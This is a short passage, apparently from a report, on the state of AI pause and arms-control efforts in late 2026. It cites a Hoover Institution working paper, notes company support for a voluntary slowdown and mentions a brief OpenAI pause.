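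Neither a general halt nor a conditional treaty was in force in late 2026. Scher and colleagues had conceded a year earlier that the political will did not exist. In June, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, found little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Several leading companies supported a voluntary slowdown, but the American president did not back it, and OpenAI's own pause in September lasted less than two weeks.
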